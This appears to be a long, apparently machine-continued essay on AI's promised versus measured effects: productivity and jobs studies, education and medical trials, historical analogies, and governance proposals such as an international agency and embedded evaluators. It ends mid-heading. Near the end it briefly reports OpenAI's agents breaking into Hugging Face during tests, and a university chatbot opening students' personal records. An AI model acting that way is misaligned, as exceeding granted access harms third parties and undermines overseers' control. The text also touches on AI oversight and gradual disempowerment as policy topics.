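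Several critics of AI promises have mistakenly focused on disputing what the systems can do. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argued that language models, the systems behind chatbots, only recombine word patterns from their training texts, and that none is general-purpose in any meaningful way. It is hard to explain so many new proofs as recombined word patterns. Rehak also argued that companies and governments decide how to use AI, a point that does not depend on the systems having limited abilities.

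### Output and pay

AI has helped some people work faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,200 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled gained about 30 per cent, while the most experienced became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

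People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 the research group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. METR repeated the trial with newer tools and estimated in February 2026 that returning participants were about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the result was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Many programmers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains.

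Gains on particular tasks had not yet changed most companies. In February 2026 Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The lack of effect so far could be the early stage of a delay like the one that followed the introduction of electric motors, but executives' estimates are also a crude measure.

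Wages have changed even less. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. People who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average. Neither their earnings nor their hours changed measurably, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Only 3 to 7 per cent of the time saved showed up as higher pay, a raise of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The surveys ended in 2024, before AI could complete long tasks on its own.

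Nothing measured so far resembles the growth that some developers expect. According to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* suggests that growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year is plausible. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites another forecast of 30 per cent or more. The American economy grew by about 2 per cent in 2025. RAND, the research institute, modelled the difference in growth between a world where AI fully replaces workers and one where it only assists them. Full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. The median was 2.6, so a minority of very fast simulations raised the average. RAND called its estimate an upper bound because it assumed that the AI would be safe and that companies would deploy it successfully. Adding the average to recent American growth would give about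 6 per cent a year.

### Jobs for young people

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026). The forecast has not failed yet, but it has become harder to test. By January 2026 Amodei was writing that AI would "disrupt" half of these jobs (quoted by Parekh, in *AI*), which could happen without employers eliminating them.

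The overall unemployment rate can hide the difficulty people have finding a first job. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to study workers aged 22 to 25. They found that this group's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay hardly changed, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners.

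The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic could also explain the decline. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firm and still found the decline. But even without AI, a firm short of money may cut junior programmers before other junior staff. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations across the economy had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet were spreading.

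In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory reported results that fit both studies. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. But young people were about 14 per cent less likely to start a job in exposed occupations than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Some young people may have taken other work or stayed in education, which would keep them out of the unemployment figures. The evidence most likely reflects a modest fall in hiring of beginners.

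Amodei had softened his tone by May 2026, when he said at an event with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, that companies could use AI either to do the same work with fewer resources or to do more with the resources they had. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, suggested that either the evidence had changed Amodei's mind or the warning had become too politically damaging. Both men supported wage protection and government-funded retraining. Dimon cited as a model the US aid for workers who lost jobs to trade with Mexico and Canada, then admitted that it had not worked because the benefits were too hard to get.

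### Schools and clinics

Whether AI helps pupils learn depends on what it does when they get stuck. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils to practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a version designed to give hints, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot, which let pupils copy answers, raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered scores in a later exam, taken without AI, by 17 per cent. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and made no difference to exam scores.

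A trial in Nigeria was more encouraging. Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank offered secondary pupils six weeks of after-school English lessons with a chatbot, guided by a teacher. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who got no extra lessons, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the AI rather than the additional teaching.

Medicine has the strongest evidence of benefit, though some of it comes from older and narrower systems than chatbots. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned half to have their breast scans read with help from AI. Radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers in that half and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. Doctors later diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference small enough to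 be due to chance. The trial shows that AI can save radiologists' time without making screening less safe, but it did not measure deaths.

OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic company, tested a chatbot that checked clinicians' decisions during nearly 40,000 visits. Clinicians who had it made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Their patients were not measurably more likely to report feeling better. OpenAI had an interest in the study's result.

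Relying on AI may also weaken doctors' skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found potentially dangerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before their centre introduced AI, and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or workloads may also have changed.

AI has begun to produce new drugs as well. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target for treating a lung disease and design a molecule to act on that target. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had only about 18 people, so a larger trial could easily have a different result. Shimabukuro (2026), in a review written with help from ChatGPT, judged that biology was speeding up but found no clinical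 evidence yet for preventing Alzheimer's disease, eliminating most cancer or doubling the human lifespan. Amodei's deadlines are years away, so this lack of evidence is only weak evidence against his predictions.

### Who has gained so far

Nvidia, which makes the chips, has earned the largest profits. In a single quarter it earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a profit margin of 56 percent, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026).

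OpenAI has yet to make a profit from its technology. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026), in The Next Web, reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. The company was spending about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. Investors were covering the difference, and part of their money paid for computing and so went, directly or indirectly, to Nvidia. Part of Nvidia's profit therefore comes from investors who hope for future benefits, rather than from benefits that AI has already produced.

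Users have probably gained more than developers. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that AI tools such as chatbots were worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, far more than developers earned from those consumers. They based this on how much people said they would have to be paid to go without the tools for a month, which averaged $98. As with Facebook, such answers may overstate the service's value. Prices are also low partly because investors are willing to bear losses, and users could lose some of their gain if investors stop doing so before costs fall far enough.

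The results so far roughly fit Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little of the value they create, but his estimate covers decades of competition, so it is too early to apply it to AI. Workers have received almost none of the measured gain as pay, and some beginners may have lost the chance of a job.

### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

Anthropic polled its staff and American adults in August 2026 and published the results in *The AI expectations gap* that October. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve.

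Anthropic's employees can see systems that the public cannot, and forecasters have done best when they extended trends in computing. But people who expect little from AI are unlikely to join an AI company, and specialists did no better than other people in Wise's study of old forecasts. The question concerns only what AI will be able to do, and a Nobel-level discovery in 2030 could still take many years to reach patients.

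### Warnings from the people who build it

The same executives also warn of disaster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI would "test who we are as a species" and doubted that political and social systems were mature enough to handle it, as Fortune (2026) reported. He has warned for years that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons.

Many of these warnings are probably sincere. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, gave up his position at Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. People have also promoted technologies they feared before, as Glenn Seaborg did with atomic energy.

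Warnings can also be good for business. A company that calls its product dangerous also tells investors that it is powerful, and a forecast that AI will replace half of junior office staff may attract employers who want to cut their payroll. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of human extinction lets investors present extreme risk-taking as a moral duty and themselves as the right people to control the technology. Pérez-Urbina found that 18 of the 19 executives and investors he studied had not signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. They may have thought a pause would not work or that less careful rivals would ignore it, but those reasons also suited their companies.

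Other critics say developers reassure people too much. Zvi wrote in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was using an essay to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when it probably would not be without further action. Ars Technica criticized the same essay for a different reason in *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), comparing many of Altman's statements to sales pitches.

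A warning can be both sincere and profitable, and its motive does not determine whether it is true. Evidence on lead in people's blood settled the argument over leaded petrol, whatever the motives on either side. Amodei's forecast of unemployment above 10 per cent can also be checked against evidence by May 2030. His warnings about weapons have no date, and governments will have to decide how to respond before anyone can check them.

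## Arguments over whether the past record applies to AI

Most promises and warnings about AI have deadlines years away or none at all, so anyone who wants to judge them sooner has to reason from earlier technologies. People disagree about what that history implies for AI. Some expect fears about AI to fade as earlier fears did. Others expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. Still others think AI differs too much from earlier technologies for their history to help.

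### Fears that proved wrong

The simplest argument is that people have feared every important technology and ended up better off. Schlott (2026) called history "a helpful guide" in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, and concluded that technology improves lives. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) used a similar history in *Law Proofing the Future* to argue against special laws for AI. In his account, breakthroughs bring wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation that protects established firms.

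*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) makes the fullest case that the past record applies to AI. It was published by ITIF, a Washington research group that gets some of its money from technology companies. The essay argues that two centuries of invention have not caused "widespread job losses, societal instability, or diminished human worth", and that AI continues the same gradual process. It says that the mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s and that recent progress came mainly from more data and computing power. It concludes that rules and practices can also adapt gradually.

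People live far better than they did in 1800, as ITIF says, but hand-loom weavers did lose their trade, and several of the fears about computers that the essay lists, including lost privacy and misinformation, came true. The good outcomes also depended partly on laws. Factory inspection, wiring codes and the ban on leaded petrol helped make technology safer, so this history is poor evidence against regulating AI.

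A technology can have sudden effects even when the ideas behind it have a long history. Physicists had studied radioactivity since 1896, but less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the bombing of Hiroshima.

The Cato Institute's *The AI Future* is more cautious and predicts at least a decade of adjustment in which people will lose jobs and communities will change. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) had already objected to using history to cut short arguments about a new invention. Thoreau was wrong to dismiss the telegraph, but his mistake doesn't show whether a particular warning about AI is sound.

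### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They called AI "normal" because they saw it as similar to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, and they contrasted this view with the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

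They distinguish several steps, in which researchers improve a method, companies turn it into products, some people begin using them, and organisations eventually change how they work. The last step is usually the slowest, especially where mistakes can kill. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it, so hospitals have good reason to be careful.

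The economist Paul David's account of electric motors in factories supports this view, and a feature published by the IMF (2025) drew the same lesson from steam, electricity and computing. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." If so, governments, companies and users would have many chances to influence the result.

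Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that the result is predictable. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what he expected AI to be like in 2026. They judged his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and those about society mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. He is only one forecaster, but Wise found the same difference in predictions made before 1940.

Evidence on adoption partly supports them. Most firms in the four-country survey of executives were using AI just over three years after ChatGPT appeared, while American factories took about 36 years after their first electric motors to get half their power from electricity. These measures are not equivalent, because a firm may count as a user if a few employees occasionally consult a chatbot. AI has reached firms much faster than electricity did, but most of those surveyed had yet to see any effect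 on their productivity. The historian Lee Vinsel called the way people were taking up AI "boring even" in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026).

Some delays in adopting AI are easier to remove than others. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cited Narayanan's point that on a given day fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7 per cent of paying ones, had been using its more capable reasoning models. O'Reilly took this as evidence that people are slow to change their habits. But in August 2025 OpenAI began sending harder questions to such models automatically, and Altman said the shares soon rose to 7 and 24 per cent. Many people had never chosen the better model from a menu, and that was easier to fix than a hospital's procedures would be.

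### AI doing AI research

AI companies can adopt their own systems without waiting for anyone else. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by January 2026.

This matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version. But faster programming does not speed up research in proportion. Suppose a project spends half its time on programming and half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 55 per cent of its former time, so it finishes only 1.8 times as fast. To speed it up much more, AI would also have to reduce the waiting, perhaps by choosing better experiments.

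In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said his framework was correct unless there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated that people and organisations would limit the pace of change. They accused many AI chief executives of technological determinism for predicting a century of progress in a few years. The accusation is a little unfair to Amodei, who made that prediction for biology but doubted a hundredfold speed-up because experiments take time. He and the three researchers disagree mainly about how much such bottlenecks matter.

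The exception for discontinuities makes the normal-technology view hard to refute. Its defenders can count slow social change as confirmation and attribute fast change to a discontinuity. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that many readers found their thesis almost tautological. The thesis would be easier to test if they forecast, for example, what share of working hours people would spend using AI by 2030.

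### Reasons to expect a break

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argued that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. He thought it almost true by definition that no jobs will remain if it does. To teach AI a task, he suggested paying people to record themselves doing it and then training AI on the recordings.

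The past record is less reassuring if he is right about what AI will be able to do. Workers displaced by machines moved to tasks that machines could not yet do, but AI might learn those tasks as quickly as people could. Horses are a common comparison. Railways at first created more work for them, because goods still had to get to and from the stations, but a forecast for horses based on the first century of steam would have been badly wrong. Cars, lorries and tractors later took over that work too, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

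But theahura's conclusion is not true by definition, because people might still prefer a human nurse or priest, and computing power might be too scarce to use for every task. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the normal-technology essay but asked "what if it's wrong?", noted that radiologists' employment and pay were still rising. He also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not yet do any 2022 job from end to end. But AI could harm workers before it can do everything, just as the power loom ruined the hand-loom weavers even though it could not work unattended.

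Researchers also disagree about whether AI acts by itself in any important sense. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models are best seen as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, as writing is. This describes the source of a model's knowledge better than it describes AI agents, which plan and carry out hours of work by themselves.

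The most serious argument for a break with the past is that the remedies that worked before may not work with AI. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, institutions could slowly stop serving human interests. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examined this theory, called "gradual disempowerment". Earlier workers gained shorter hours partly because employers needed their labour. German metalworkers' 1984 strike helped to shorten their working week, but a strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' work.

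Jedlička replied that such scenarios are themselves deterministic, because they show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, whereas real people would notice, organise and change direction. They probably would, but they might not do so in time. British workers protested for decades before Parliament limited their hours, and by then many weavers had lost their livelihoods.

### Different ideas of how history works

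*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that much of this dispute is about how technological change happens rather than about AI itself. It divides the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. Some in each camp treat their expectation as certain, others only as probable. The camps disagree on whether intelligence can exist outside a living brain, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether progress keeps accelerating.

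Belief in constant acceleration is much older than computers. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output doubled at regular intervals and extended the pattern to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later accepted that any one technology eventually slows down, but argued that the next takes over and improves even faster. Past data cannot show whether this acceleration will continue, because a trend that will last can look the same as one about to end.

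The choice of starting date also affects what a precedent implies. Electricity took about forty years from the first factory motors to produce a surge in productivity. The same delay for AI would have ended in 1996 if counted from the first workshop on artificial intelligence in 1956, but would end in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT. ITIF stresses AI's long history, while people who expect decades of delay usually count from a much later date. The history of electricity doesn't show which starting date is right.

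Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in a coming transformation can encourage companies and governments to race for it, which may help bring it about. But they understate how much technical evidence can settle. Researchers can measure whether AI agents can complete most of the tasks in AI research, and the answer should change minds in one camp or the other.

### Testing a comparison

Saying that AI is "like electricity" could mean that it will be useful everywhere, that it will take decades to raise productivity, or that governments should bring it to poor areas. To make such comparisons precise, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, proposed asking where in human activity a technology acts, on what principle it organises things there, and by what technical mechanism. For example, an index and a chatbot both help people find information, but an index points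 to a source, while a chatbot composes an answer from patterns in its training data.

Qadri and colleagues also separate consequences of the mechanism itself from those that depend on human choices. The printing press necessarily made it possible to produce thousands of identical texts, but splitting the Catholic Church also required translators and princes willing to protect reformers. Qadri and colleagues developed the framework for AI's effects on culture, but the table applies a simplified version to economic and political comparisons.

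| Comparison | Where it acts | Mechanism behind the expected effect | How AI may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Factories and offices | Owners gain most after reorganising the work | AI can do some of the reorganising |
| Power loom | A skilled task | Displaced workers look for tasks machines cannot do | AI may learn those tasks too |
| Atomic energy | National security | Scarce materials and large plants make control easier | Finished models are easy to copy, though training them takes many scarce chips |
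| Telegraph | Movement of information | Faster news helps people who lack facts | AI also writes the news |

A historical comparison can hold in some industries but not others. A hospital with old records and strict procedures resembles a steam-era factory, but a new software company does not, because it has no old systems to replace. If reorganisation delays the gains from AI, productivity should rise first in companies with little to reorganise, and researchers can check whether it does.

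Several comparisons can also be useful at once. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with computers for its continuity with the recent past. But people may choose whichever comparison suits them, and even a single case can support different lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how writers have used the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear technology. One lesson drawn from it is that rivals will reject rules that preserve one country's lead, but some researchers still think that new technologies may need equally ambitious international controls.

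### Two successes out of seven

Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success in the next case by adding one to the number of past successes and dividing by the number of past cases plus two. If two of seven earlier technologies had kept their main promise, a count invented for illustration, the estimated chance that AI will do so would be (2+1)/(7+2), or about 33 per cent. The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely before any cases were seen.

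With only seven cases, the estimate is very uncertain. If the assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is between about 9 and 65 per cent. Small changes to the invented record also change the estimate.

| Invented record | Estimated chance of success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 33% | 9–65% |
| 3 of 7, after changing one verdict | 44% | 16–76% |
| 6 of 12, after adding five medical technologies, four of them successes | 50% | 25–75% |
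| 1 of 3, if the seven overlap so much that they count as three | 40% | 7–81% |

A verdict is easy to change because "main promise" is vague. Electricity relieved farm families of a lot of hard work but did not bring Steinmetz's four-hour workday, so a judge could count its main promise as either kept or broken.

Adding medical technologies raises what statisticians call the reference class problem, the difficulty of choosing which past cases to use when estimating what will happen in a new one. AI could belong with general-purpose technologies, weapons, communication systems or medical advances, and each class would give a different estimate. Historians also choose cases after learning how they turned out, and they leave out inventions that have been forgotten.

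Laplace's rule treats every case as a separate draw from the same population, but the past cases overlap. Broadcasting and computers needed electricity, the internet at first ran largely over telephone lines, and promoters of radio repeated what others had said about the telegraph. People who expect AI to break the pattern also deny that it belongs to the same population as the earlier technologies, so the calculation cannot be used to rebut them.

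The problem with applying the past record to AI is clearest in predictions of extinction. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that because technology has never wiped out humanity, any estimate of the risk should start from zero. Laplace's rule would give 1/9, or 11 per cent, for the next technology after seven that did not cause extinction. Counting 200 years without extinction instead would give 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent, for the next year. Neither figure deserves much trust, and a clean record cannot show that the risk is zero, since nobody would be alive to record a failure.

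A few cases can still show how a technology comes to have its social effects. Radio in Germany is only one case, but what changed when Hitler's government took over the broadcasts is strong evidence that control of a medium can reverse its political effect. Applying this to AI means checking whether the same conditions exist, such as one group controlling a system that millions of people rely on for news. Jedlička likewise looks for recurring mechanisms in history without expecting AI to repeat any one precedent.

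### Acting without a probability

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson imagined scientists warning the head of a government agency that a new technology could do enormous harm, without being able to say precisely how likely that was. He argued that policymakers should address such risks now, even though they are hard to quantify. On this view, optimists misuse history if they treat the absence of past catastrophe as proof of safety. People who fear AI would also misuse it if they treated one ignored warning, such as the one about leaded petrol, as proof that the next is right.

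A decision often requires less precision than a forecast. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a harm of $100 billion. It is worth taking if the chance of harm is above 1 per cent, so an official who cannot tell whether the chance is 5 or 50 per cent can still decide. If the precaution costs $30 billion, the chance has to be above 30 per cent, so the right decision depends on which estimate is correct.

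Tokson's argument is therefore strongest for precautions that have few drawbacks and that governments can reverse. The American ban on CFCs in most aerosol sprays was one, since manufacturers could use other propellants. Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors also followed a warning about a real danger, but it probably increased deaths from air pollution.

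## Institutions from earlier technologies now proposed for AI

Governments and AI companies have started to act without waiting for agreement on the probabilities, and many of their proposals copy institutions from earlier technologies. A copied institution is likely to work only if AI shares the features of the earlier technology that made the original succeed.

### Four precedents and a workshop

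*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people already wanted to govern AI in similar ways. For each, he asked whether people agreed on how to use the technology, whether governments could control the physical resources it needed, and how well public and private bodies worked together.

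| Precedent | Main form of control | Result | When it might suit AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Treaties and inspections | Dozens of countries could have built weapons, but only ten did | Risks are grave, development is expensive, and inspectors can monitor the hardware |
| Internet | Public funding, then private standards bodies | Fast innovation, but governments lost some control | Risks are minimal |
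| Encryption | American export controls | Determined users got it anyway | Vermeer advises caution |
| Genetic engineering | Voluntary pauses, then guidelines | Worked in the 1970s, failed in 2018 | Risks are grave, but development is cheap |

Vermeer concluded that governments control objects much better than they control information. AI involves both, since training takes scarce chips but a finished model is only a file.

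He counted a bad result as a failure only if it came from a breach of existing controls, which favours technologies with few controls to breach. That may be partly why he thought the early internet might be a best case for private leadership, though he acknowledged its drawbacks. He also chose his four cases because people were already discussing them, so they cannot show how often each approach works.

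RAND also tried using history in a one-day workshop in June 2024 (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025, *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*). Twelve people, including business leaders and two former members of Congress, each received one of two stories about a happy future with AI in 2045. They worked backwards to the decisions that might lead there, a method called backcasting. Over lunch they heard about investment booms, the monopolies of the late nineteenth century and machines that displaced workers, then revised their answers.

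The participants mostly questioned the stories in the morning and talked more about how institutions might change in the afternoon. Many expected AI to concentrate economic power, and some thought governments might eventually regulate AI services as utilities, like electricity. But the organisers did not formally evaluate the effect of the history lessons or include a comparison group without them. The discussion may have broadened simply because people had already spent the morning on their objections.

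### An international agency

In 2023 Sam Altman suggested a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

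A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to during Britain's presidency. The Manchester summit is due in November 2027, according to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The outline does not specify who would appoint the experts or what would happen to a company that refused them.

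Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, and AI inspectors could similarly count chips in large data centres, but a finished model fits on a hard drive and would be harder to track. The cost of reaching a given level of ability is also falling quickly, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres. An inspection agency might therefore be able to monitor the leading companies but only slow others that are trying to catch up.

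The nuclear treaty also offered members access to civilian technology in return for accepting inspections. Vermeer thought an AI agency would have to assure countries that they could share the benefits without building their own research industry. Neither Guterres's framework nor the compact will attract much support from poorer countries without a similar offer. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) cites a UN finding that seven rich countries belonged to all of the prominent international efforts to govern AI, and more than a hundred belonged to none.

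RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* traces international co-operation on technology to the telegraph union of 1865, long before the atomic agency. The telegraph union could do without inspections because a country that ignored its rules had more trouble sending its own messages abroad. An AI agency would need inspections, since a country might gain an advantage by secretly breaking a safety agreement.

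Vermeer's other condition was broad agreement that the risks are grave, which he did not find in 2024. Agreement has grown since then. In June 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on limits on how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But the heads of Nvidia and Meta still wanted to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

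### Examiners inside the company

Government examiners work with the largest American banks all year, because outsiders cannot judge a bank's loans from its published accounts. AI companies also know much more about their risks than outsiders do.

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026), the auditor Anna August describes a university that hired her to check a chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions. She discovered that it had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but did not officially record it, and no rule required them to. European duties to report serious incidents with high-risk AI start only in December 2027 and would not cover a harmless near miss like this.

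On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving staff of the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's, and compared this to having resident bank examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety information because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

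Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much those redactions could matter. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers knew how much they had to take on trust.

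Like METR, bank examiners keep their findings confidential, but the agencies they work for can fine a bank, order it to change its practices and remove its executives, and the bank cannot send the examiners away. METR has no such powers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raised this objection in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first compared the plan to bank supervision. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and was too close to the industry. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees.

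The objection about power is convincing, but METR's access still lets outsiders learn things they otherwise could not. Supervisors with legal power can also fail. Federal Reserve supervisors had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before the bank collapsed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

The American government has so far left such checks to the companies. In September 2026 their executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, which Anthropic says includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the commitment puts company boards in charge of audits and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone.

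August proposes legal duties instead. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed deadline, and allow independent audits of their testing as well as their products. Auditing the testing matters because OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during tests in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders knew.

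### Computing power for those the market leaves out

Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Governments, businesses and charities would share the cost of the pools. Some public schemes already exist. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot that gives researchers computing time, and the European Union subsidises supercomputers for start-ups and scientists.

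The closest precedent for a computing co-operative is rural electrification in the United States, where public loans paid for power lines that private companies thought unprofitable. Power lines last for decades, so a farmers' co-operative could spread the cost of one over 25 years. But AI chips become outdated in about five years, so a computing co-operative would have to recover their cost about five times as fast and then borrow again to replace them.

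Access alone may not help much either, as the Kenyan electricity trial showed. Chesterman notes that 750 million people lack stable electricity and more than two billion lack internet access. A regional pool of chips would do little to help them directly. People who have a phone and an internet connection can often use a commercial chatbot for free.

Public computing may do more to keep some expertise outside the large companies. In 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked. Participants in RAND's workshop worried that universities could not afford even to reproduce commercial results, which left governments dependent on the industry for technical advice. Public pools of chips could help researchers test companies' claims and build models for languages that attract little investment.

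### Who pays for harm

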